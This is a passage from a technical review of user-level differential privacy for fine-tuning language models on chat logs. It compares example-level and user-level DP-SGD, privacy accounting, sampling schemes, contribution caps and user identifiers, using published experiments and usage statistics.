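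VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences, so it weakens when a sequence is repeated. With thirteen or more copies, the group privacy formula gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Google's announcement acknowledges that the model can generally supply a fact that occurs in many sequences, which is consistent with the guarantee. The announcement adds that user-level differential privacy would be a better choice where the data clearly maps to users.

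The later work supports the main parts of the 2023 finding, but only separately. Repetition exposes text in a 12-billion-parameter model, attacks work better when they combine evidence from several passages than when they use single ones, and a model with a per-sequence guarantee can still reproduce frequent text. It is still unknown whether an attacker could detect frequent users of a large assistant trained with a reasonable per-conversation ε.

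### When the difference is small

For people with few examples, per-example and user-level guarantees are close. Chua and colleagues also used the Enron emails, but they kept occasional senders, whom the 2023 study had mostly filtered out. The median sender in their version has two emails and the most prolific has 5,049. If ε = 1 for each email, half the senders have at worst ε = 2, with δ multiplied by about 3.7. For the person with 5,049 emails, the formula gives no meaningful guarantee. A single ε for the dataset doesn't show that the people who contributed the most have the weakest protection.

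The difference is also small for content that a person mentions only once, like the password pasted into a single conversation. If forty conversations concern forty unrelated subjects, only the person's participation becomes easier to detect, and this happens more slowly than if the conversations were alike. In the table for Gaussian noise, the detection rate for forty unrelated examples is 80 per cent, but the attacker must know the direction of the combined shift, which in practice means knowing the texts. An attacker who has only other writing by the same person would learn little, because user inference relies on what the texts have in common.

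A person is also harder to find, on average, when there are many other users. When Kandpal and colleagues extended the Reddit data from four months to six, which nearly doubled the number of accounts, the AUROC fell from 60 to 56 per cent. But an average is a poor guide to the risk for someone with a distinctive signature. Few regular users of an assistant write about entirely unrelated things, because their job, family and way of putting things usually stay the same even if the subject changes every day.

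## How can DP-SGD be made to protect everything a user wrote?

DP-SGD can protect everything a user wrote in two practical ways. Example-level sampling (ELS) keeps the training loop the same but adds more noise. User-level sampling (ULS) changes the loop to sample users instead of conversations and to clip gradients per user.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) works out exact guarantees for both methods and compares them on a language model. Chua and colleagues studied the same two methods at about the same time, calling them Group Privacy and User-wise DP-SGD.

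### The two algorithms

ELS cuts down the data, then trains as usual.

1. For each user, pick at most G examples at random and discard the rest.
2. Run ordinary DP-SGD on the remaining examples, including each one in a batch with probability p, with σ set high enough to hide all G examples from any one user.

ULS keeps all the data and uses a different loop.

1. At each training step, include each user independently with probability q.
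2. For each of these users, pick at most G examples at random and compute their gradients.
3. Average the user's gradients and clip the average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, one per user, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected number of users in the batch and update the model.

G affects privacy only in ELS. In ULS, clipping the average limits each user's influence on a step to C, however many conversations are averaged, so G affects only the amount of computation and the quality of the average.

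ULS also uses more of the data because it can pick different examples each time it draws the same user. If G = 10, ELS discards thirty of the forty conversations about Parkinson's disease before training starts, while ULS uses ten at a time and may eventually use all forty. Because ULS averages over each user's examples, someone with one conversation has about as much influence on a step as someone with forty. In ELS, a user's influence grows with the number of examples, up to G.

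ULS resembles federated learning, in which phones compute updates on their own data and send only the updates to a server. Ganesh and Charles point out that neither ELS nor ULS would work there as described, because a phone may be offline when the server selects it. A developer with all the logs in a data centre can sample any users or examples.

### How much noise hides a whole group?

The group privacy formula gives more noise than necessary for ELS, because it doesn't account for how DP-SGD forms its batches. Charles and colleagues used the fact that one user's examples rarely land in the same batch.

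Suppose a user has ten examples and each enters a batch with probability 1 per cent. The number that enter follows a binomial distribution, so it is 0 in 90.4 per cent of steps, 1 in 9.1 per cent and 2 in 0.4 per cent. Three or more enter in about one step in 9,000. Each example's gradient is clipped to length at most C, so the user can shift the summed gradient by at most C in most steps, and hardly ever by anything close to 10C.

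Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. It compares two lists of T numbers, one for each training step, measured in units of C:

- P is the distribution of the list when every number is noise from N(0, σ²).
- Q is the distribution when every number is the same kind of noise plus X, with a new draw of X from Binomial(G, p) at each step.

ELS then satisfies (ε, δ) user-level DP with

δ(ε) = max over S of { P(S) − e^ε · Q(S), Q(S) − e^ε · P(S) }

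This is the definition of DP rearranged to give the smallest δ that works in both directions. The bound is also tight by the theorem, meaning that for any smaller δ, the guarantee fails for some model and dataset.

Theorem 2 gives the same formula for ULS, except that X is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. A user counts as one record, so G does not appear.

The proof of Theorem 1 has four main steps.

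1. Consider one training step, and fix both the model so far and the other people's examples in the batch. The user's presence does not affect which of these examples DP-SGD draws, so a bound that holds for every fixed choice also holds for the random one.
2. Subtract the other people's gradients, which are now known. This leaves either noise alone or noise plus the sum of the user's clipped gradients.
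3. That sum is a long list of numbers whose direction can vary. A lemma from earlier work shows that it is no easier to detect than a single number shifted by X.
4. Combine the T steps with the composition property.

To show that the bound is tight, Charles and colleagues describe a one-parameter model. Each of the user's examples has a gradient of full length in the same direction, and everyone else's gradient is zero. An attacker who sees this model after every step sees exactly the numbers in the theorem.

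For users with several examples, the theorem gives a much smaller ε than the generic bound. With 2,000 steps, p = 1 per cent, σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a normal approximation to the theorem gives an ε of about 1 for a user with one example and about 14 for a user with ten. Charles and colleagues describe the growth as nearly linear in G, whereas the generic bound grows exponentially. When they used a σ of 0.5 or 1, the generic calculation gave no finite ε for larger groups.

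An ε of 14 is still a weak guarantee. The developer in this example would have to raise σ from 2 to about 19 to bring ε back to about 1. Hiding ten examples therefore takes a little less than ten times the noise needed to hide one.

### Which method adds less noise?

Charles and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of gradient computations per step, B. ELS computes gradients for B examples, while ULS computes them for G_ULS examples from each of M users, so B = G_ULS · M.

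Let L_ELS be the greatest length of any example's gradient, and let L_ULS be the greatest length of any user's average gradient. If these are also the clipping lengths, the noise in the final update has a standard deviation of σ_ELS · L_ELS / B for ELS and σ_ULS · L_ULS / M for ULS. Substituting B / G_ULS for M shows that the noise from ELS is no greater than the noise from ULS exactly when

L_ELS · σ_ELS ≤ G_ULS · L_ULS · σ_ULS

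The condition depends on how much one user's gradients differ. The more they cancel, the shorter their average, so the developer can clip it to a shorter length and add less noise. For 16 gradients of equal length L, the condition becomes:

| Cosine between a user's gradients | Length of their average | ELS adds no more noise if σ_ELS / σ_ULS is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.25 L | 4 |
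| 0.1 (slightly similar) | 0.40 L | 6.3 |
| 1 (same direction) | L | 16 |

Suppose every user has 16 examples, and both methods use all of them with a sampling probability of 1 per cent. When σ_ULS = 2, the same normal approximation implies that σ_ELS must be roughly 15 times as large for equal privacy. ULS then adds less noise unless the cosine is above about 0.87. When σ_ULS = 1, which gives weaker privacy, the ratio is roughly 12, and ELS does better once the cosine is above about 0.53. The advantage of ULS therefore shrinks as the developer accepts a larger ε.

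Charles and colleagues conjecture that, in this setting, σ_ELS is never more than G times σ_ULS. If so, ELS never adds more noise than ULS when all of a user's gradients are identical. They could prove only a weaker version, which uses a different measure of privacy loss and covers one of the two directions in the definition. The intuition is that one large exposure causes more privacy loss than several small ones with the same total. ULS includes either all of a user's examples in a step or none, while ELS spreads them over many steps.

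Which model turns out better depends on the batches as well as the noise. With a budget of 1,024 gradients, ELS can draw examples from up to 1,024 people, while ULS with 16 examples per person can draw from only 64.

A developer could estimate L_ULS for its own logs by measuring the average gradients of a sample of users. Charles and colleagues did this in their experiments and found that the median length of these gradients was a better guide in practice than the maximum. They acknowledge that choosing a clipping length from the data is common but not private, and they leave finding a private method to others.

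### Tests on a language model

Charles and colleagues first compared ULS and ELS on an artificial task, estimating a population average from 256 users with 16 data points each. Even with only one data point per sampled user, ULS did about as well as ELS or better in every setting. Using more points per user helped when each user's points varied widely, when ε was small, or when the compute budget was large.

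They then fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on two datasets. Stack Overflow has 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of the programming site. CC-News has 708,241 articles from 8,759 websites, and each website counts as a user. Contributions are very uneven in both. In the training data, the median Stack Overflow user has 183 examples and the largest contributor has about 194,000. For CC-News, the median is 16 and the maximum is about 24,000.

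The model was first trained on C4, a large collection of web text. To keep the fine-tuning data out of this earlier training, the researchers removed near-duplicates of both datasets from C4, along with every page from Stack Overflow or from an address that appears in CC-News. They tested budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step, and tuned the learning rate and clipping length for each method.

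- On Stack Overflow, ULS did at least as well as ELS in every setting. Its advantage was greatest at small ε and large compute budgets.
- On CC-News, ULS did better in many settings, especially at small ε or with a large budget, but not in all of them.
- Both methods always produced a better model than no fine-tuning at all.

In their blog post, Ganesh and Charles list wanting "more privacy" among the cases in which ULS was not the better choice on CC-News, but the paper reports that a small ε (stronger privacy) favoured ULS. The noise analysis supports the paper's result, so the blog post is probably wrong on this point.

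More computation helped ULS more than ELS. In ELS, extra computation can only go toward bigger batches, and the benefit levels off. In ULS, it can go toward drawing more users or averaging more examples from each, so when one stops helping, the other can be increased instead. Having more users, however, helped ELS more.

CC-News has few websites, which are treated as its users, so the researchers calculated the noise as if it had ten times as many. With more users, each one is less likely to enter a batch of a given size, so a given ε needs less noise. The CC-News results therefore indicate what a developer with about 74,000 such users might achieve. The models actually trained on CC-News have a weaker guarantee than the stated one.

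### A second comparison

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. BookSum has no author labels, so they used all the summaries of one book as the privacy unit. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, so far fewer coordinates need noise.

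They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. These are the best results for each method:

| ε | Enron, ELS | Enron, ULS | BookSum, ELS | BookSum, ULS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

ULS did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2. The noise added for privacy had a much larger effect. Without it, the ULS model's perplexity on Enron was 18.64, almost ten points lower than at ε = 8.

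The comparison may also be slightly unfair to ELS. When a user had fewer examples than the cap, the ELS software repeated some of them to reach it. This affected many Enron senders, half of whom have at most two emails, and the researchers suspect that it made the ELS models worse.

The best way to choose examples also differed between the two methods. For ELS on Enron, taking each sender's longest emails worked best. For ULS, it was best to join all of a user's text and take a random chunk at each step, which ELS cannot do because it fixes its examples in advance. ULS was also less sensitive to the clipping length, probably because averaged gradients vary less than single ones.

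ELS is easier to build because it needs only a cap on the data and a different calculation of σ. ULS also requires changes to how the software loads data and clips gradients. When the differences are as small as those on Enron, some developers may reasonably prefer ELS. The case for ULS is stronger for a developer who has a large compute budget and wants a small ε.

### Why a theoretically optimal algorithm did poorly

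In theory, ULS adds more noise than it needs to. It scales the noise to C, the most that one user's average gradient could change the sum. If users' averages are nearly the same, replacing one user's average with another's changes the sum by much less.

An algorithm by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu takes advantage of this. At each step, it checks whether most of the users' average gradients are within some distance τ of each other. If they are, it removes the outliers and adds noise proportional to τ instead of C. Otherwise, it stops without producing anything useful. Asi and Liu proved that this gives the best possible trade-off between privacy and accuracy, assuming all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

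Chua and colleagues tested whether real text meets the algorithm's requirements. In most settings, the algorithm adds less noise than ordinary ULS only if τ is below a tenth of C. On the Enron and BookSum data, τ was about equal to C.

That is a long way from the target. Two average gradients of length C are 0.1C apart only when the cosine between them is 0.995, which means they point in almost exactly the same direction. When all examples come from one distribution, the distance between users' average gradients shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples averaged, so reducing it from C to 0.1C would take about a hundred times as many examples per user. The tests used at most 50 examples per user. This estimate also assumes that users differ only by chance, but a nurse and a programmer will ask an assistant different things, and averaging more of their conversations won't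 remove that difference.

Other theoretical methods are also hard to use in practice. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues showed in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* how to convert any example-level DP algorithm into a user-level one. If each user has m examples, the conversion needs roughly √m times fewer users for privacy than keeping one example per user does. With 100 examples each, a tenth as many users might be enough. But the conversion has to search for a subset of the data on which the algorithm is stable, and Charles and colleagues note that this search can take too long to be feasible.

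In *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) call existing algorithms for this problem impractical in many large-scale settings, partly because the number of users they require grows with the number of model parameters. Their work concerns convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also a global one, but training a language model is not a convex problem.

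### Random batches in theory, shuffled batches in practice

The guarantees for ELS and ULS assume Poisson sampling, in which each example or user enters each batch independently. Batch sizes then vary from step to step, which is awkward for hardware that works best with fixed-size batches. Developers therefore often shuffle the data and take fixed-size batches in order. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) explains that leading implementations of DP-SGD often do this but still report the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

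Charles and colleagues also shuffled examples for ELS and users for ULS, but calculated the noise as if they had drawn them independently. They consider this reasonable for comparing algorithms, but say nobody should use it to report a guarantee for sensitive data.

Shuffling changes the privacy guarantee because the steps are no longer independent. In one pass through shuffled data, each example appears exactly once, so evidence that it was in one batch is also evidence that it was not in the others. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the true guarantee can be substantially weaker than the reported one. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to several passes through the data and described how to do real Poisson sampling at scale by preparing the batches on many machines in parallel.

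The size of the gap depends on the settings. Che and Xu (2026) report in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that audits have found privacy losses up to four times the reported value. A developer who reported ε = 2 could therefore have a true ε of 8.

Che and Xu studied random allocation, a newer scheme that uses each example in exactly k training steps, chosen at random from all t. Batch sizes vary less than with Poisson sampling, and the model is about as good as with shuffling. The privacy loss can also be computed exactly, whereas nobody has yet found a tight calculation for shuffling.

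Che and Xu proved that a developer who uses random allocation can safely reuse the Poisson formulas with certain accounting methods based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Their proof covers one of the two directions in the definition, the one such methods usually report. Reusing the formulas is unsafe with methods that track the full distribution of the privacy loss, such as the one Charles and colleagues used. With those methods, the developer can calculate the guarantee for random allocation directly or assume a slightly higher sampling rate.

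The analysis covers one clipped unit at a time, so it should apply to ULS, where each user is one unit. ELS would need an extension because it draws up to G units for each user separately.

Very uneven contributions can also tempt developers to change the sampling. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), which describes user-level DP for the SwiftKey phone keyboard, reports that some users had about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. The developers drew sentences with equal probability but allowed each user at most one sentence per batch, which improved the model's predictions.

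The rule limits each user's influence on a step to C, but users with more sentences appear in more batches. Someone with 67,000 sentences could be in a large share of the batches, while someone with 20 would rarely be in any. A single ε for all users therefore has to be based on how often the most prolific user takes part. If the developer used the average rate instead, the stated guarantee would overstate the protection for the people who contributed the most.

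### The cost at scale

Even example-level DP needs extra computation and memory, because the software must find the length of each example's gradient before clipping it, whereas ordinary training computes only the total gradient for the batch. Storing every example's gradient separately would take far too much memory for a large model, so current software calculates the lengths without storing the gradients.

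This shortcut needs extra memory that grows with the square of the sequence length, up to a limit set by the width of the model, according to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026). Ullah and colleagues instead estimate the gradient lengths from random samples and account for the resulting errors in the privacy analysis. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on long texts and matched the quality of standard DP-SGD with much less memory and computation.

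*FlashDP* (2025) reports training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with DP on four GPUs at 90 per cent of the ordinary speed. Its software clips the gradient for each layer separately. These results suggest that clipping is no longer a serious obstacle for models of this size, but both systems clip the gradient of each example rather than each user's combined gradient.

ULS clips only each user's average gradient, which the software can compute like an ordinary batch gradient if it handles one user at a time. But it has to group the data by user and distribute those groups across many machines. Charles and colleagues built a system that does this, and report that its capacity grows in proportion to the hardware.

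Developers can speed up the software more easily than they can add people to the data. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under many levels of noise. They used the results to predict the best model for a given ε, amount of computation and number of people. Each person contributed one sequence in their experiments, but they say the analysis also holds when people contribute several, as long as the developer counts people rather than examples.

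McKenna and colleagues found that the best model under DP is usually at least ten times smaller than the best model without it. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for instance, the best size was about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without it. A private model also needs to process much more text for its size. Without DP, the usual advice is about 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, they recommend between 1,000 and 100,000. Much of this can be the same text used repeatedly.

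Extra computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the model hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best size was 114 million parameters. This happens because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise only up to a point. Once each batch includes a large share of the users, adding more increases the privacy loss, and the developer has to raise σ to compensate. The developer then needs more people or a larger ε to benefit from more computation.

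McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally with DP could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Only the largest assistants have that many users. Google later trained VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, but its privacy unit is a sequence, so Google could count billions of sequences. With a user-level method, it would have had to count people.

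These estimates are for models trained from scratch. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on chat logs starts with a model that has already learned most of what it needs. In the Stack Overflow experiments, data from about 342,000 users was enough to improve a model with 350 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues leave open how private fine-tuning scales, and Charles and colleagues leave open how ELS and ULS behave as models grow. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods on a model with billions of parameters, or on AI assistant logs.

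## How many conversations should each user be allowed to contribute?

ELS and ULS both need a cap, G, on how many conversations one person may contribute. In ELS, G limits how many of a person's conversations enter the training set. In ULS, it limits how many the software uses each time it samples that person. Ganesh and Charles describe the default choice, a cap so high that nobody reaches it. A few people may then contribute many conversations, and the noise has to be large enough to hide their contributions. A lower cap needs less noise but discards some conversations.

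Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. Of these, 900 have 2 conversations each, 90 have 20 and 10 have 500, which makes 8,600 in all. ELS would train on the following data under three different caps:

| Cap | Conversations kept | From 900 light users | From 90 regular users | From 10 heavy users | Largest share from one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 (23%) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 3,800 (44%) | 47% | 47% | 5% | 0.5% |
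| 500 | 8,600 (100%) | 21% | 21% | 58% | 5.8% |

Raising the cap from 2 to 20 nearly doubles the data, but the noise then has to hide up to 20 conversations per user instead of 2. For a strong guarantee, the noise in ELS is roughly proportional to the last column, which rises about fivefold. The increase is less than tenfold because, at a fixed batch size, each conversation in a larger training set enters fewer batches.

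Because users contribute unevenly, a high cap requires more noise relative to the size of the training set. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise for a population in which everyone had 32 examples, and the cap made almost no difference because the training set grew as fast as the number of examples per person that the noise had to hide. In the example above, only 100 people have more than 2 conversations, so the training set grows much more slowly than the cap.

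### Bias against noise

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, gave the general analysis of this trade-off. They began with a simple task, publishing the sum of everyone's contributions. If user i contributes xᵢ and the cap is T, the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T)

The first term is the average size of the Laplace noise, and the second is the amount that the cap cuts off. Raising the cap T by 1 adds 1/ε to the noise and reduces the amount cut off by 1 for every user still above the cap. This is worth doing as long as more than 1/ε users are above it, so the best cap equals the contribution of the user ranked 1/ε (rounded up) from the top.

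The best cap for publishing the total number of conversations in the example with ε = 1 is therefore 500, the largest contribution, which keeps the error to at most 500. A cap of 2, the median user's count, raises the bound to 6,602 because it leaves out 6,600 of the 8,600 conversations. With ε = 0.05, the best cap is the twentieth-largest contribution, which is 20, and the bound is 5,200. A cap of 500 would raise the bound to 10,000.

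Earlier work had suggested the median as a rule of thumb for capping each user's contributions. Amin and colleagues tested it on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people and found that no fixed percentile works for every ε, because each discards too much data at some values and needs too much noise at others.

For training a model, they proved a bound on the error from three sources: the bias from capping, the ordinary error from limited data, and the noise. The noise term depends on the largest share of the training set that one user can supply. The bias is small if the cap leaves most of the data in place, or if users are so alike that it hardly matters whose data the developer discards. The bound shows which factors affect the error but is too loose to use for choosing a cap. With a cap of 20 in the example, its simplest form allows a bias of about 1.5 on a scale where the error cannot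 exceed 1.

They also found that if the same few people always supply a fixed share of the data, the developer must either add enough noise to hide them or cap their contributions so tightly that the data stays skewed, no matter how much data there is. In simulations of such populations, the best cap affected only two to eight people. An assistant that grows by attracting new users should do better, because each person's share of the data shrinks.

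### How many conversations do people have?

Like the example, public chat logs have many occasional users and a few very heavy ones. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT models to people who agreed to share their chats. They released 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has almost the same average.

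Most people contribute fewer conversations than the average. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a later and larger version of WildChat, which had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses after filtering. There are only about 692,000 more conversations than addresses, so at least 62 per cent of the addresses have exactly one conversation, and the median is 1.

The filter removed 3,099 other addresses, which had 677,000 conversations between them, an average of about 218 each. They accounted for 0.2 per cent of addresses and 21 per cent of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded them because they were probably shared networks, so some may be whole offices rather than heavy individual users. One person's conversations may also be spread over several addresses, so the true median per person could be higher than 1.

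Published medians can also mislead if they leave out occasional users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports a median of 8 sessions per user in a subset of WildChat, but only for the 7,955 users with more than three sessions. The excluded sessions must have come from at least 24,000 other users, so at least about three-quarters of the subset's users had three sessions or fewer.

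Hicke and Tomlinson describe only the shape of the distribution for a commercial assistant, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The number of days each person used it roughly followed a power law, with most people active on few days and a long tail of frequent users.

### Which cap gives the best model?

Chua and colleagues tried three caps on the Enron emails, choosing each sender's emails at random for ELS. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

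| Cap | ELS, ε = 1 | ELS, ε = 8 | ELS, no noise | ULS, ε = 1 | ULS, ε = 8 | ULS, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 30.13 | 23.00 | 34.37 | 30.12 | 22.87 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 28.74 | 19.88 | 35.02 | 30.29 | 19.67 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 28.51 | 19.53 | 34.01 | 29.87 | 18.64 |

Without noise, more emails per sender always helped. In ELS with noise, the best cap was 5 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8, which fits the theory that a weaker guarantee permits a higher cap. On the book summaries, caps of 2, 5 and 10 gave nearly identical results, and a cap of 20 was slightly worse at ε = 1 and ε = 3.

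Chua and colleagues conclude that ULS consistently improves with a higher cap. Their Enron results do not quite support this, since when they added noise, a cap of 5 did worse than a cap of 2 at every ε. The differences are under one point, so chance or imperfect tuning might explain them.

Charles and colleagues tested a much wider range of caps for ELS. The best caps were about 128 examples per user on Stack Overflow, where the median user has 183, and 16 on CC-News, where the median is also 16. Similar caps worked well across different values of ε and different amounts of computation, so they recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per user as a rule of thumb.

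The median number of examples per user may work as a cap because it limits each user's share of the training set. Suppose there are N users and the cap is G. If G is no higher than the median, at least half of the users have enough examples to reach it. The training set then has at least G·N/2 examples, so one user supplies at most 2/N of it, twice the share each user would have with a cap of one. Above the median, this limit no longer holds and the share can rise quickly.

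This is compatible with the finding that the median is a poor cap for sums, because discarding data affects the two tasks differently. Every contribution discarded from a sum adds to the error. In training, the hundredth conversation from one person probably teaches the model less than the first conversation from someone new, so discarding it does less harm.

The rule is only a starting point. The median Enron sender has two emails, yet a cap of 2 was 1.4 points worse than the best cap at ε = 1 and 1.6 points worse at ε = 8. This comparison is imperfect because the ELS software repeated emails from senders who had too few. Charles and colleagues also caution that their rule may not work for every dataset. If the median user in a chat log has only one conversation, as in WildChat, a somewhat higher cap is worth considering.

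### Many users and few examples each

In ULS, the developer has to divide a fixed amount of computation between sampling more users and using more examples from each. With ε = 4 on Stack Overflow, Charles and colleagues found it best to use one example per user until a batch had 512 users, and only then to increase the number of examples per user (G). At every compute budget they tried, the best G was at most a tenth of the number of users in the batch.

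Earlier experiments in federated learning used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users, because communication with phones limits how many users can take part. In a data centre, 64 examples from each of 4,096 users gave a better model for about the same computation.

To avoid training many models, Charles and colleagues predict the noise in advance:

1. Start with a small G and a small number of users per batch, M.
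2. Estimate how much the noise in the average update would fall if G doubled, and how much it would fall if M doubled.
3. Double whichever reduces the noise more.
4. Repeat until G · M reaches the computation budget.

Doubling G helps by shortening each user's average gradient, but each doubling helps less than the last. If the cosine between a user's gradients is 0.1, going from one example to two shortens the average by 26 per cent, while going from 16 to 32 shortens it by only 9 per cent. Doubling M spreads the noise over more users, with the same diminishing returns as any increase in batch size. The paper's formula for step 2 compares only σ, which never falls when M grows, so the rule makes sense only if σ is first divided by M, as it is in the paper's expression for the noise.

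*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies ULS to Enron, using G emails from each sender who has at least G and all the emails from each sender who has fewer. This keeps heavy emailers from dominating an update without repeating anyone's emails.

### Does it matter which conversations the developer keeps?

Chua and colleagues compared several ways of choosing ten emails per sender. Two picked the emails with either the highest or the lowest perplexity under the original model. For ULS, they also tried joining all of a sender's emails and taking a random chunk.

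| Selection rule | ELS, ε = 1 | ELS, ε = 8 | ULS, ε = 1 | ULS, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 | 30.2 |
| Longest | 35.0 | 28.2 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Shortest | 35.2 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 31.2 |
| Most surprising | 35.3 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 30.2 |
| Least surprising | 35.3 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 30.7 |
| Random chunk | – | – | 34.0 | 29.9 |

In ELS, the best and worst rules differed by at most half a point, less than the difference between a good and a bad cap. Choosing the shortest emails clearly hurt ULS. On the book summaries, all the rules were within about 0.1 of each other. The developer therefore has little reason to build anything more elaborate than random selection.

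All these rules use only one user's records and a model that has not yet seen the private data, so one person's presence cannot change which of another person's emails the software picks. Capping contributions is harder when conversations have several owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works in rounds. Each user proposes as many records as their remaining allowance permits, and the software keeps a record only if all its owners propose it. This enforces everyone's cap quickly on very large datasets, but it does not by itself stop one person's departure from changing a long chain of later choices.

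There are alternatives to a hard cap. In *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) prove that giving data points different weights can outperform a cap. For estimating averages, *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) reports much lower average error than the strategy of Amin and colleagues. Charles and colleagues think it is unclear how to extend weighting methods to language models, because calculating the best weights requires a formula that predicts the resulting model's quality.

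### Choosing the cap without leaking data

The cap can reveal something about the users. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) point out that if an analyst derives the cap from the data without DP, the formal guarantee no longer holds for anything that follows. This applies even if the analyst only looks through the data to get a feel for it, without computing any statistics.

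For example, suppose the cap is the median number of conversations per user, and 501 people have 2 conversations while 500 have 20. The median is 2. If one of the 501 leaves, the two middle values are 2 and 20, so the median becomes 11. Each of the 500 heavier users now contributes nine more conversations, so one person's departure has added 4,500 examples to the training set, far more than the noise was meant to hide.

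The simplest way to set the cap is to choose it before looking at the logs, using public datasets or general knowledge of how people use such products. Amin and colleagues note that a percentile is intuitive, so a practitioner may be able to guess it well. A poor guess makes the model worse but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

The developer can also estimate the median with DP:

1. Sort users into bins by their number of conversations, such as 1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on. Each user is in exactly one bin.
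2. Add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the number of users in each bin. One user changes one count by 1, so this step is ε-differentially private.
3. Add up the noisy counts from the lowest bin until the total passes half of all users, and take the cap from that bin.

With ε = 0.1, each count is off by about ten people on average, which hardly matters if there are 100,000 users. The developer must then train with ε = 0.9 to keep the total at 1. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) also estimates the median number of samples per user with Laplace noise and uses the rest of the privacy budget for the main task. It then drops every user with fewer samples than the estimate, which would be a bad choice for a chat log because it removes the light users.

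Training with several caps and keeping the best model would use up privacy with every run and take a lot of computation. Setting G in ULS by measuring users' gradients also uses their data, even though G does not appear in the ULS privacy formula. Measuring gradients on a public dataset with known authors would avoid this.

### Whose conversations count for less?

Capping reduces the influence of the heaviest users, and they use assistants differently from everyone else. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Bing Copilot users by the number of days on which they were active:

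| Share of conversations about | 1–10 days | 11–25 days | 26 or more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

If the light, regular and heavy users in the example behaved like these three groups, a cap of 2 would reduce the share of programming conversations from about 7.9 to 5.4 per cent and raise the share of travel conversations from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. ULS has a similar effect because it gives every user about the same influence, so the 900 light users have about 90 per cent of the total, as they do with a cap of 2.

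Capping probably loses less information about heavy users than these figures suggest. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations and changed little afterwards. Zhu and colleagues found that people settle into a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions and use these for a wide variety of tasks. A small random sample of a programmer's conversations may therefore show fairly well how they talk to an assistant, even if it misses most of the problems they ask about.

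Whether the new mixture is a distortion depends on what the developer wants. Capping gives too little weight to programming and professional work if the model should do well on the average conversation, but if it should serve the average person, the uncapped log is skewed, since ten people out of a thousand supply more than half of it. Some of the heaviest use may also be automated. In the later WildChat data, Hicke and Tomlinson found large numbers of prompts that looked automated because they were built from identical templates.

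## Who counts as one user?

The developer groups conversations by an identifier, such as an account number, cookie or device number, before capping or averaging them. User-level DP then protects all the conversations that share an identifier. If identifiers and people don't match one to one, the guarantee covers more or fewer conversations than a person would expect.

Companies are not always clear about which identifier they mean. For *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked experts what a privacy label for DP should include. One expert expected a label to make companies that advertise user-level DP admit that "what we actually mean is device-level DP". Google's *Mayfly* (2024), a system that publishes statistics from people's devices, explicitly defines its unit as one device for one period. One application guarantees ε = 2 for each device and calendar week.

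### Accounts that don't match people

Suppose a developer guarantees ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each identifier.

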